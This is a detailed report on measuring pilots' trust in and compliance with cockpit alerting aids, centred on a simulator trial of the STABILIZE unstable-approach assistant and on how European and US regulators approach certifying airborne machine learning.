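Behaviour also does not show why someone relied on a system or ignored it. In the second SATI simulation, some controllers ignored a conflict detection tool because they thought it was unreliable, and others because it was of no practical use to them. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* describes a survey of 108 pilots who had received conflicting information in the cockpit, often from a certified display and an uncertified tablet application. Most acted on the certified system. Their reasons included trust, but also that they had to use it, that they had trained with it, and that it showed the more hazardous situation.

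To measure how much pilots rely on an assistant's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, researchers have to include some problems that the assistant misses. They then compare how soon these pilots notice the problems with how soon pilots without an assistant do. A few misses make pilots suspicious, so researchers can collect only a little of this data from each pilot.

### Two pilots and twenty alerts

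Suppose two pilots each receive the same 20 alerts, 12 true and 8 false. A pilot makes the right choice by acting on a true alert or disregarding a false one. The table uses invented counts to compare these two pilots with a third who acts on every alert.

| | Pilot A | Pilot B | Acts on every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| False alerts acted on | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
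| Compliance | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Right choices | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Pilot A's higher compliance rate overstates how well A uses the system. A acts on true and false alerts at almost the same rate (83% and 75%) and makes no more right choices than someone who acts on every alert. Pilot B disregards one more true alert than A but avoids five needless responses.

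The share of right choices is also an incomplete measure, because it treats both errors as equally serious. If disregarding a true alert is 19 times as harmful as acting on a false one, the ratio assumed earlier for setting the threshold, Pilot A's errors add up to 2 × 19 + 6 = 44 units of harm and Pilot B's to 3 × 19 + 1 = 58. Acting on every alert would add up to only 8. Pilot B tells true alerts from false ones far better, but when a needless response does so little harm by comparison, neither pilot should disregard any alerts. A trial should therefore report responses to true and false alerts separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

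This method works only if researchers know which alerts were true. In a simulator, they can repeat the approach without the pilot's correction to see whether it would have become unstable, but they cannot do this with airline records.

### Measuring calibration

A trust score can't show whether trust is calibrated, because no point on a seven-point scale is the correct one for a system with a precision of 85%. Researchers can instead ask pilots how many of the next 20 alerts they expect to be true, and how many of 100 approaches without an alert they expect to be unstable. For the SafeClouds model at an airline where 4% of approaches are unstable, accurate answers would be about 17 and 2. Comparing each estimate with the true figure shows whether a pilot overtrusts or undertrusts the system, both when it gives an alert and when it doesn't. Pilots may also find counts like these easier to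 understand than a trust level of 57%.

A pilot can correctly estimate how often alerts are true on average and still be unable to tell a strong alert from a weak one. To measure this ability, researchers can ask pilots for the probability that each alert is true and calculate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. Suppose a hypothetical assistant gives 100 alerts, of which 80 are each 95% likely to be true and 20 are each 45% likely. A pilot who gives the average, 85%, every time would score about 0.13, while one who gives 95% or 45% as appropriate would score about 0.09. Asking after every alert would disrupt a flight, so this test suits recorded approaches that pilots watch in a separate session.

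### Eye tracking and brain measures

Eye trackers can show what pilots check while an assistant is silent. Merritt and colleagues describe experiments in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. In a process-control study that Goillau and colleagues cite, the more reliable a subsystem was and the more people trusted it, the less often they looked at it.

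Checking an automated system less often can be rational. Moray and Inagaki showed that the rational strategy with a perfectly reliable system is never to monitor it, so researchers need a standard for how often a pilot ought to look. People can also look at a display without paying attention to it. Two research teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate complacency.

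A glance after an alert is hard to interpret. A pilot who looks at the airspeed when STABILIZE appears may doubt the message or may already be correcting the speed. Only the pilot's next action or a later interview can show which.

Brain activity is an even less direct measure of trust. Activity in the default-mode network, a set of brain regions, tends to accompany lapses of attention. Merritt and colleagues suggest looking for it in people who have stopped monitoring automation, but this is a proposal for research, not a tested measure of complacency. Heart rate and pupil size respond to effort and stress, both of which rise on approach whatever the pilot thinks of the assistant. They could help show whether an alert adds to workload, but an increase in either would not mean that the pilot distrusts the alert.

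### How well trust scores predict behaviour

In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students' trust after training correlated only modestly with their later behaviour. Its correlation with reliance on silence was 0.31, so trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in that reliance. With 80 students, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Trust did not significantly predict compliance with red cues, and the students' confidence in their own work predicted neither behaviour.

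Even 0.31 may overstate the correlation between trust and reliance among people who use the same system. The calculation covered all 80 students, half of whom had a better system that they trusted more and relied on more. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between the systems. However, a single rating out of 5 is a crude measure of trust, and a better questionnaire might predict reliance more accurately.

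Behaviour can also change while scores on trust questionnaires stay the same. When a new threshold made the mine-detection aid give more false alerts, Knocton and colleagues found no difference in trust scores, but participants who did not know about the change became more willing to report a mine.

The 2025 validation gives a much more favourable result. Trust scores, together with age, education and a few other measures, explained over 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the products. But participants rated both trust and intention within minutes, after reading the same short description, and asking people whether they trust a product and then whether they would follow it is close to asking the same question twice. Pilots on approach also have to consider procedures, a colleague and a controller.

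An airline should not use a trust score to predict how many alerts its pilots will heed. The score can still help explain a change in behaviour that the airline has measured directly.

### How many alerts a trial needs

Twenty alerts per pilot are too few to show reliably that pilot B chooses better than pilot A. For an estimated share *p*, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of independent alerts. To estimate a compliance rate near 70% to within 10 percentage points, a trial needs:

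*n* = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81

A pilot's responses to different alerts are correlated, because some pilots habitually comply more than others. If each pilot supplies *m* alerts, the required number of alerts rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike one pilot's responses are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different pilots) to 1 (always the same). The table assumes a value of 0.2.

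| Alerts per pilot | Alerts needed | Pilots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 4 | 130 | 33 |
| 8 | 194 | 25 |
| 20 | 389 | 20 |

Each extra alert per pilot reduces the margin of error by less than the one before. On this assumption, no trial with fewer than 17 pilots could reach the 10-point margin, however many approaches each pilot flew. With five pilots, the margin would still be about 18 points even after an unlimited number of alerts. Two pilots who fly as a crew and respond together count as one pilot in these calculations.

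A trial comparing two alert messages needs about 94 independent alerts for each message to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 40% to 60%. If half of the alerts tell pilots something they already know, the trial needs about twice as many to compare compliance with only those that tell them something new.

These alerts would accumulate slowly in ordinary flying. The SafeClouds model would issue one on about one approach in 40, so collecting 81 alerts would take more than 3,000 approaches. Simulator trials can collect them faster by making problems more common, but this may itself make pilots more willing to believe an alert. Such trials are therefore better for comparing two messages than for predicting how often pilots will comply in service.

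### A combination of measures

No single measure gives both the size of an alert's effect and the reason for it, so a trial should combine several.

| When | What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before pilots use the assistant | Their actions on matched approaches without it | What they would have done anyway |
| After training | The three-item trust score, and how many alerts in 20 they expect to be true | Whether training gave them accurate expectations |
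| During the flights | Responses to true and false alerts, response times and glances at the instruments | Whether they act on the right alerts, and what they check first |
| On a few flights with a deliberate miss | How soon they notice the problem | Reliance on silence |
| Just after each flight | Whether they already knew, believed the alert and had time to act | The reason for each response |
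| After some months | The same score and estimate, and how long the alert was switched off | Whether trust and use last |

The order of approaches with and without the assistant should vary between pilots, since practice alone will improve some results. If a trial can include only some of these measurements, it should prioritize the responses to true and false alerts and the short interview. These show what share of new alerts pilots heed, which is needed to calculate events averted and can't be replaced by any trust score.

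## A simulator trial of an assistant that predicts unstable approaches

The SafeTeam project tested the STABILIZE message with airline pilots in Munich and published the results in June 2025. Beller and colleagues wanted the assistant to prompt pilots to correct an approach while they still can, and to prepare them to go around if they can't. They had too few pilots and flights to test either effect directly, so they asked whether the assistant improved pilots' awareness, left their workload unchanged and seemed trustworthy and usable.

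The abstract nevertheless says the results demonstrate a safety benefit, especially in getting pilots to go around. The data are much too limited to show this, and the body of the report says that no firm conclusions can be drawn about go-arounds.

### How often crews continue unstable approaches

Crews rarely go around when their approach is unstable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. The Foundation has since repeated the 3% figure, which agrees with the study of 79,766 recorded approaches. Unstable approaches contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020, according to IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches*.

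Some evidence suggests that a prompt would help. In a survey for the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots who had gone around were four times as likely as those who had continued the approach to say that a colleague on the flight deck typically prompts go-arounds. A message on the display might have the same effect, but the survey doesn't show that the prompts caused the go-arounds, and a display is easier to ignore than a colleague.

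### The simulator and the approaches

The Munich simulator has a cockpit similar to that of an Airbus A320 but simulates a Dornier 728, a shorter and lighter twin-engined jet. The simulator has no flight management system, the computer that normally helps airline pilots plan a descent. Each pilot flew with a researcher in the other seat, who helped with tasks such as setting the flaps. The trial therefore tested individual pilots, without a first officer who might notice the excess speed.

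The model makes one prediction, when the aircraft is four nautical miles from the runway. Besides speed, height, wind and flap position, its inputs include the aircraft's mass, the airport weather report, which pilot is flying, how long the flight has lasted and the number of holding patterns flown. Some of these cannot have been very informative in a simulator session that began on the approach.

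If the prediction was bad enough, the word STABILIZE appeared in yellow on the primary flight display, in the area that shows the autopilot modes. Pilots liked the position because they already look there.

| Approach | Start | What made it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 knots, lined up with the runway | A tailwind that grew during the descent |
| Base intercept | 220 knots, before the turn towards the runway | An instruction to hold 150 knots until four miles, with a tailwind |
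| Short intercept | 220 knots, flying away from the runway | A shortcut that joined the final approach only about six miles out |

The base intercept gave pilots little time to slow down. Their briefing gave a final approach speed of 127 knots, and the trial allowed up to 10 knots above that. A pilot who held 150 knots until four miles had about 25 seconds to slow to 137, and could tell without a model that this would be tight. The scenarios were still realistic. All the pilots said they encounter something like the short intercept at work at least occasionally.

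After a practice flight, each pilot was due to fly every type of approach twice, once with the assistant and once without, using Munich's other runway the second time. A script randomized the order. Comparing each pilot's own flights with and without the assistant is a good design, but it works poorly with so few people. The assistant was on for either the first or the second half of a session, and with four pilots there is a 31% chance that at least three would have it in the second half, after more practice.

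Five pilots from three airlines took part, but the analysis of awareness covers only four. The 24 approaches in the results are all theirs, six per pilot.

### From 53% to one in eight

The model's recall fell at each step from recorded data to the simulator.

| Test | Unstable approaches | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test on recorded airline flights | Not stated | Not stated | 53% |
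| Simulator's autopilot following recorded approaches | 88 | 21 | 24% |
| Pilots in the simulator | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

If its recall had matched the offline result, the model would have flagged about 47 of the 88 re-flown approaches. These approaches came from an airline outside its training data. An autopilot probably also flies more smoothly than the original crews did, which would change the variation in pitch and roll that the model uses.

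Beller and colleagues then added 8 knots to the airspeed the model received, because the Dornier flies approaches more slowly than an A320. They also set the cut-off at a 5% risk of instability.

The adjustments did not visibly restore the recall. If the true recall had been 53%, the model would have had only about a 2% chance of catching one or none of eight unstable approaches, compared with about 40% at a recall of 24%.

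All 24 predictions put the chance of a stable approach between 94% and 99%. With a cut-off of 50%, the pilots would never have seen the message. The trial used an adjusted cut-off, but the model still put the risk below 5% for seven of the eight unstable approaches.

One of the two alerts was true and the other was false, which is no better than guessing could produce. Two alerts on randomly chosen approaches would include at least one true alert 57% of the time. Pilots could also learn almost nothing about an approach from the absence of an alert, since 7 of the 22 approaches without one were unstable (32%), compared with 8 of all 24 (33%).

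The change of aircraft may explain much of this, but the definition of "unstable" also changed. SafeTeam reports that when the original developers labelled their training data, they counted excess speed between 1,000 and 500 feet only if it was above 15 knots and the aircraft was in instrument conditions. The trial counted anything over 10 knots from 1,000 feet down. An approach that was 12 knots fast at 1,000 feet but slowed down before 500 feet was therefore unstable in the trial, but could have been labelled stable in the training data.

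Seven of the eight unstable approaches were too fast, so this mismatch could explain several of the misses. The researchers could check this by applying the old limits to the 24 recordings.

The eighth approach was unstable only because it left the glide path. Five approaches in total left it, mostly close to the runway. A deviation in the last mile is very hard to predict from four miles out.

### Why the model finds the obvious cases

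Beller and colleagues suspect that training biased the model towards obvious instability, which pilots recognise without help. This is likely because the developers labelled each approach by how it ended, which depends partly on what the pilots did after the four-mile point.

Suppose 100 crews are 15 knots too fast at four miles, and 80 of them slow down in time. A model trained on these records estimates a 20% risk of an unstable approach in this situation. With a 50% cut-off for alerts, it alerts none of the crews, including the 20 who needed an alert.

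Now suppose that another 100 crews are 45 knots too fast with their flaps up. The model flags all of them, and 95 end up unstable. But these crews can read their airspeed without the model, and they cannot lose 45 knots in a mile, so the alert will not save the approach, though it might prompt a go-around.

Beller and colleagues propose new labels that show whether an approach's instability was preventable. For each recorded approach, developers could use the wind and the aircraft's weight and drag to calculate whether prompt action at the prediction point would still have brought the approach within limits. They would then train the model to identify approaches that pilots can still stabilize.

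Better labels would lead to more alerts that pilots see as needless. In the example, an alert to all 100 crews who are 15 knots fast would reach the 20 who need it, but also the 80 who would have slowed down anyway. Beller and colleagues accept that an earlier, more useful alert may be less precise, but they do not say how many needless alerts pilots would tolerate.

However, training on obvious cases can't fully explain the trial's result. The trial used a cut-off of only 5% risk, low enough to catch many borderline approaches if the model had recognised them. The differences in aircraft and limits probably mattered too.

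### One go-around

Pilots continued seven of the eight unstable approaches and went around on one. On that one, the model had predicted an unstable approach. The pilot wrote afterwards that the decision to go around was already forming and that the assistant helped to confirm it and carry it out.

This is one pilot's account of one decision. If pilots go around on 3% of unstable approaches, the chance of at least one go-around in eight such approaches is 22% without any assistant. Pilots in a simulator, with researchers watching and a gate at 1,000 feet in their briefing, may well go around more than 3% of the time.

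The model did not flag any of the seven continued approaches, so they provide no evidence about whether pilots disregard alerts. The trial produced only one true alert, which the pilot heeded, and one alert is too few to estimate a compliance rate.

Beller and colleagues also do not report how many of the eight unstable approaches occurred with the assistant on, so readers cannot tell whether it reduced their number. The comparison would have been too small to settle the question, but it would have shown the direction of any difference.

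### Agreement as a substitute for trust

Beller and colleagues thought trust was too difficult to measure directly with so few pilots and so little exposure to the assistant. They instead measured whether pilots agreed with the model, treating agreement as a precursor of trust. After each approach, pilots rated its stability from 0 (completely unstable) to 1 (completely stable), and the researchers compared these ratings with the model's predictions.

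The correlation was 0.26 (p = 0.098), which is weak and not statistically significant. The test was also one-tailed, meaning that it looked only for a positive correlation, although the researchers had listed a negative one among their hypotheses. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.2. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.14 to 0.59. (The published statistics imply 26 pairs of ratings, two more than the number of approaches.)

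Even a stronger correlation would not have shown that the pilots trusted the assistant, because the display was off for half of these approaches. In addition, the model made its prediction at four miles, whereas the pilots gave their ratings after the approach, when they knew how it had gone.

The researchers did ask pilots more direct questions after each assisted approach, including how strongly they agreed with the tool and how much it had influenced any decision to go around. The results do not include the answers. The session timetable also lists a trust questionnaire, but the only end-of-session scores reported are for usability.

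### Awareness, workload and usability

The assistant's only significant effect was on situation awareness. On a scale from 1 to 11, pilots rated how well they had noticed critical information, understood what was going on and foreseen what would happen next. The average rating was 9.56 with the assistant and 8.19 without it (p = 0.013).

The model seems unlikely to have caused this, because at most two of the 12 assisted approaches included an alert. On the others, pilots saw only a blank space. The difference was greatest on the standard approaches, the easiest ones, where the average rose from 8.00 to 9.92. On the other two types, it rose by about 1.1 points.

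The silence may have reassured pilots. A pilot who expects an alert whenever something is wrong may feel well informed when there is none. If so, the higher rating is a warning sign, because pilots were relying on silence that carried no information, given that the model missed seven of eight unstable approaches.

The trial did not test that explanation, and others are possible. Pilots knew when the assistant was on and what it was for, so they may have expected to be more aware, or they may have paid more attention to their speed because the experiment was about stability. More practice in the second half of the session could also have helped. Beller and colleagues suggest that even a crude message may direct pilots' attention to possible deviations, and simply knowing that the system is there might do the same. The ratings measure how aware pilots felt, not what they knew, so they cannot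 show which explanation is right.

Average workload, however, was slightly higher with the assistant, at 7.85 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 6.51 without it (p = 0.142). Beller and colleagues call the assistant "workload-neutral", but only 18 of the 24 questionnaires were complete enough to use. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about three, so they do not rule out extra work in a busy phase of flight.

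Three pilots completed the usability questionnaire, which has ten standard statements and gives a score from 0 to 100. Their scores were 65, 77.5 and 85, averaging 75.8, which counts as good. But a one-word message that rarely appears is bound to be easy to learn and not very cumbersome. Beller and colleagues attribute the comment about the go-around and the description of a needless alert to one pilot, so the others may never have seen the message in flight.

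### What pilots said afterwards

The interviews are the most useful part of the trial, because the pilots gave reasons and suggested specific changes. But the evidence from them is narrow, since every pilot quotation that Beller and colleagues print comes from one of two people. The researchers used ChatGPT to help sort the transcripts into themes, which they checked by hand.

Both of these pilots thought four miles was too late to rescue a fast approach and wanted the message to name the parameter at fault. One estimated that a pilot needs "three more seconds" to work out what a general alert refers to, which is more than a tenth of the time left before the gate. When the alert is false, the pilot may keep searching because there is no fault to find.

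Others worried that more detail would clutter the display. Participants in the 2023 workshops had decided against naming the parameter, and the four-mile prediction point also came from that earlier work. Some of these preferences did not hold in the simulator.

One pilot doubted that a black-box classifier could do better than a calculation of drag from the aircraft's weight, the wind and the remaining distance. The doubt is fair, because such a calculation could show the crew how much speed they have to lose and whether they have room to lose it. The trial did not compare the model with such a calculation, or even with a simple rule such as "more than 20 knots fast at four miles".

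The pilots blamed fast approaches on controllers' speed requests, shortcuts, and crews who extend the flaps late to save fuel. When a crew has knowingly accepted the extra energy, an alert would help only if it warned them that their plan to lose that energy would no longer work.

One pilot saw more value in the assistant as a training tool. After a flight, it could show pilots at what point their pitch or speed control tends to slip, so they could practise that. This use doesn't depend on pilots believing a message within 25 seconds, but it wouldn't help on the approach in progress.

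### What a decisive trial would need

Beller and colleagues say that the trial raised the assistant from level 4 to level 6 on the nine-point technology readiness scale. The trial showed that the model can run in real time, receive data from an aircraft simulation and display a message to a pilot, but the higher level is not evidence that the predictions are good or that pilots act on them.

Before another trial with pilots, the developers should test the model on the simulated aircraft, using the same definition of "unstable" in training and testing. They should also set a minimum recall for the model to reach. If it still misses most unstable approaches, asking pilots whether they trust it would be of little use.

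Researchers can study pilots' responses without waiting for a better model. They could trigger the message themselves on some approaches that are becoming unstable and some that are not, and withhold it on other unstable ones. This would give them enough true alerts, false alerts and misses to measure how pilots respond to each, and let them choose the precision of the alerts. Developers would still have to test separately how well any real model works.

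To find out why awareness ratings rose, a trial should include flights on which the assistant cannot give alerts but pilots believe it is on. If ratings rise just as much on these flights, the predictions are not the cause. To test whether pilots know more or only feel that they do, the researchers could also stop the simulation at four miles and ask them to estimate their speed at the gate.

The pilots should fly in crews of two, in an aircraft type they know, so that the trial tests whether the assistant adds anything to what a colleague would notice. The fairest comparison is with equipment that airlines can already buy. SafeTeam describes a Honeywell system that calls out when an aircraft is too high, too fast or wrongly configured between 950 and 450 feet, and then announces "Unstable" if the problem persists. It uses fixed limits, so pilots can check it. A learned prediction is worth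 using instead only if the benefit of an extra mile or two of notice outweighs the harm from its errors.

The main results should be the number of approaches that end unstable, the share of those on which crews go around, and the number of needless go-arounds, each measured with and without the assistant. A trial would need about 190 unstable approaches in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the go-around rate from 3% to 10%, and more if each crew flies several. If a third of approaches were unstable, as in Munich, the trial would need about 1,140 approaches across both conditions, or 285 hours at the Munich rate of 15 minutes each.

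The earlier study *Evaluation of an Approach Stabilization Advisory system* suggests what kind of trial is practical. It recorded the gaze and heart rate of 15 commercial pilots as each flew four approaches in a full flight simulator. These 60 approaches were two and a half times as many as in Munich, but still far too few to measure go-arounds.

*Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions* (2022) describes a quicker method. The experimenter paused the simulation at 500 feet and asked the pilot whether to land or go around, which produced 65 decisions from only four pilots. The question reminds pilots that they could go around, so the method would overstate how often they do. It could still help researchers choose between versions of the message before they run the full trial.

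## Approving an assistant and monitoring the response to it

Even after a good simulator trial, a developer has to satisfy an aviation authority before its assistant can be used in airliners. As of December 2026, the authorities are still writing their rules for machine learning. Approval can establish how accurate a model is before it enters service, but each airline has to find out for itself how often its pilots heed the alerts.

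### The rules in late 2026

Europe began its work on certifying airborne machine learning with general requirements, while the United States began with individual projects. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer call these approaches "top-down" and "bottom-up", respectively, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they leave to people. Level 0 automates the handling of information, with no link to decisions. Level 1 helps people gather information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time. STABILIZE would be Level 1, while a version that flew the go-around itself would be Level 2.

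EASA publishes its guidance for developers as concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and further AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

Regulators are developing formal rules separately. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's section on high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA sets special conditions for individual applications. The UK CAA has consulted on its own special condition because existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

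EASA is also limiting what it will accept at first. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers must train the model offline on labelled examples, and the model may not perform functions at the two highest design assurance levels, A and B. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA told the training magazine Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that a model may not keep learning in service. Developers must introduce updates through a controlled and documented process.

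The FAA applies its existing rules where it can and settles new questions in an "issue paper", a document that records how one applicant will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes. Collins chose this function because the pilot can ignore the advice and a failure would have only minor effects (level D). The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two organizations agreed on a method of compliance.

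This is a useful precedent for STABILIZE, but an approach assistant is a harder case. The Collins network replaced a conventional algorithm, so engineers can check its answers against the original, and a poor choice of cruising altitude mostly wastes fuel. No existing algorithm gives the right answer about how an approach will turn out, and the crew has only seconds to judge the assistant's prediction.

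The joint industry standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on human factors is also a draft with the same target date. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that the leaders of the FAA and EASA will hold regular reviews of certification routes and flight-deck automation, which may bring the two agencies' approaches closer.

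### Which requirements concern the pilots

Most of the technical requirements concern the model's accuracy. The table groups the main ones from EASA's framework by what a regulator can learn from them.

| Requirement | What the applicant has to show | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning assurance | The model reaches its stated performance, including on new data | Accuracy |
| Data management | The data are correct and represent the flights the system will serve | Accuracy |
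| Operational domain | Where the system works and what nobody should use it for | Accuracy; also heeding, if pilots know the limits |
| Operational explainability | Pilots get relevant information about an output, in time to use it | Heeding |
| Human factors | Alerts, training and override suit a realistic role for the pilot | Heeding |
| Recording and monitoring | The operator can detect problems in service and investigators can reconstruct events | Both, if the records include the response |

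EASA recognises that people may trust a system too much or too little, and warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." Its suggested questions about in-service monitoring cover degraded performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour, but an accurate alert that crews routinely ignore does not clearly fit any of these. EASA also suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic. A regulator could raise the problem there by asking the applicant what share of alerts pilots heeded in trials.

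The framework deals more firmly with over-reliance. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that EASA has moved the subject from its ethics guidance to its human-factors guidance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that people who oversee a high-risk system understand the tendency to over-rely on it and can disregard its output. The law protects the pilot's freedom to ignore an alert, but leaves it to the developer to make alerts worth following.

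Pilots' reliance on an assistant can also undermine its safety assessment. A developer may argue that a failure to alert has only minor effects because pilots will check their speed anyway. If pilots stop checking when the display is blank, that argument fails, and the assistant may need a higher assurance level than the one it received.

### The British review of STABILIZE

The UK CAA examined STABILIZE during its development, partly through a demonstration in the Munich simulator. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) reports the CAA's conclusions. The CAA's international arm was a partner in the project, so this was not an outside review, but the conclusions were still unflattering.

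Pilots in focus groups had said that they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it. The review concluded that the prediction would be nice to have but would not contribute to pilots' initial decisions, and that any changes should focus on corrective actions, such as using the speed brakes or extending the flaps. It warned that pilots may disregard the messages if they find them unreliable or unnecessary. Focus groups are weak evidence that pilots usually recognise unstable approaches, because pilots cannot report the ones they did not notice.

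The CAA decided it was too early to take a regulatory position. It wants tests at more kinds of airport and in more conditions, simulator studies with pilots of varied experience, and a formal review closer to live trials. It also calls for continuous monitoring of the model's performance. An air traffic control assistant from the same project had no way to detect model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as traffic or procedures change.

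### Introducing the assistant

An airline can begin by running the model on normal flights without displaying its predictions to crews. If the model produced one alert in every 40 approaches, an airline with 40,000 approaches a month would collect about 1,000 predictions in a month. The airline could use these to measure the model's precision on its own flights and how often crews slow down or go around without a prompt.

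The airline then has to tell pilots the conditions in which the system fails. One page is enough to list the measured precision and recall, the aircraft and airports covered, and the information the model does not receive, such as the controller's speed instructions. The page should also state that a blank display does not mean the approach is stable.

Simulator training should include true alerts, false alerts and misses. A session of eight approaches could have three true alerts, two false alerts, one miss and two uneventful approaches. Instructors should not announce these events in advance, because pilots who had no warning of a resolution advisory in training seemed to react better to real ones. Afterwards, instructors should explain that the session contained far more alerts and misses than a normal month of flying, or pilots will overestimate how often the assistant errs.

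In *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) recommend scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and no answer is clearly right. They want instructors to assess whether pilots notice their own confusion, say so and deal with it in time. The paper is conceptual and has no trial data. Such scenarios suit training for a diversion planner better than for STABILIZE, because a crew 25 seconds from the gate needs a default response more than a discussion.

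The default response to an alert could be a short exchange in which the monitoring pilot calls out the speed and the flap setting, and the flying pilot answers "correcting" or "going around". The crew would still decide what to do, but they could not skip the decision, and the airline could tell a considered refusal from an alert that nobody noticed.

The display should go live on some aircraft first. If the airline chooses these aircraft at random from one fleet, the rest of that fleet provides a fair comparison until the rollout is complete.

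### Recording alerts and asking why

For every alert, the airline needs to record the time, the model's output, the message that appeared, the position of any mute switch, and what the crew did with speed, flaps, thrust and flight path. Routine flight data monitoring covers the aircraft's movements but may not include the message. ECA and IFALPA want a reliable way to reconstruct what a system showed the pilot at any moment. The developer has to build this in before installation.

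Collision avoidance offers a model for the rest of the process. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* recommends that airlines train their pilots, give them a way to report RAs and problems with TCAS, analyse the reports, share the findings with them, and use flight data to follow up RAs. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey* also recommends feedback to the crews involved and the organisations that train them.

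The flight data cannot show why a crew responded as it did, so the airline has to ask the crew. A form sent to the crew's tablet the same day could offer the same five reasons as for TCAS, from "not noticed" to "overridden". The airline should also ask whether the crew was already correcting the problem. It should send the form to some crews who did respond as well, for comparison and so that receiving it does not feel like an accusation.

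The airline should then tell pilots what it did with their answers, because crews who never hear back will soon stop filling in the form. If forty crews report that the alert appears whenever controllers at a certain airport ask for 170 knots, the airline can tell those crews whether it has changed the alert or raised the matter with air traffic control.

### Protecting crews who report

An assistant creates a new kind of evidence against pilots. If a crew continues an unstable approach, the record now also shows that they were warned. Pilots who fear that record may go around needlessly, mute the alert or answer the form defensively, and the airline will then lose the information it wanted.

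European rules already require flight data monitoring programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. Regulation 376/2014 protects people who report safety occurrences, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. This is the principle of "just culture", under which people are punished for gross negligence but not for honest mistakes. Neither set of rules overrides national criminal law.

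ECA and IFALPA also want airlines to keep the data confidential and out of criminal or administrative proceedings. An airline should therefore settle several points in writing with its pilots before the display goes live:

- disregarding an advisory alert is not in itself an offence
- only a named gatekeeper, ideally one the pilots' association accepts, can link an alert to a crew
- managers see totals, and no total covers so few flights that colleagues could guess the crew
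- nobody calculates a compliance score for an individual pilot
- using the records to retrain the model requires separate consent

The ban on individual scores also makes statistical sense, because seven or eight alerts a year are far too few to score a pilot fairly. Ziakkas and colleagues add that just culture becomes more fragile when people see an algorithm's recommendation as authoritative, because blame then falls easily on whoever departed from it. The airline's investigators should know the model's error rate at least as well as the pilots do.

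### Matching the remedy to the cause

TCAS shows why the reason matters, since its engineers and operators have tried a different remedy for almost every kind of failure.

| Main cause | Remedy for TCAS | Equivalent for an approach assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Alert needless | Prevent the situation, or alert more selectively | Withhold the message once the crew is clearly slowing down |
| Instruction misunderstood | Reword it | Name the parameter at fault |
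| Response late or weak | Practice, or let the autopilot respond | Practise the default response |
| Conflict with a controller | Give the RA priority | Tell crews when to refuse a speed request |

Many needless RAs arise because TCAS does not account for an aircraft's plan to level off. Suppose an airliner is climbing to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft. At high altitude, TCAS issues an RA when the two are about 35 seconds from meeting at their present speeds. At 2,100 feet per minute, the airliner climbs 1,225 feet in that time, so an RA can sound while it still has 225 feet to climb. At 1,500 feet per minute, it climbs only 875 feet in that time, so it levels off before reaching the 35-second threshold.

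IATA and EUROCONTROL advise pilots to keep to 1,500 feet per minute or less in the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent, where this is safe and practical. Airbus's TCAS Alert Prevention function, TCAP, does much the same automatically. When TCAS reports nearby traffic as the aircraft approaches its selected altitude, the autopilot or flight director reduces the vertical speed early. This prevents needless alerts without depending on the pilot's trust. About two thirds of the RAs in the European radar study were instructions to level off, so the potential benefit is large, but the study did not separate aircraft with TCAP from those without it.

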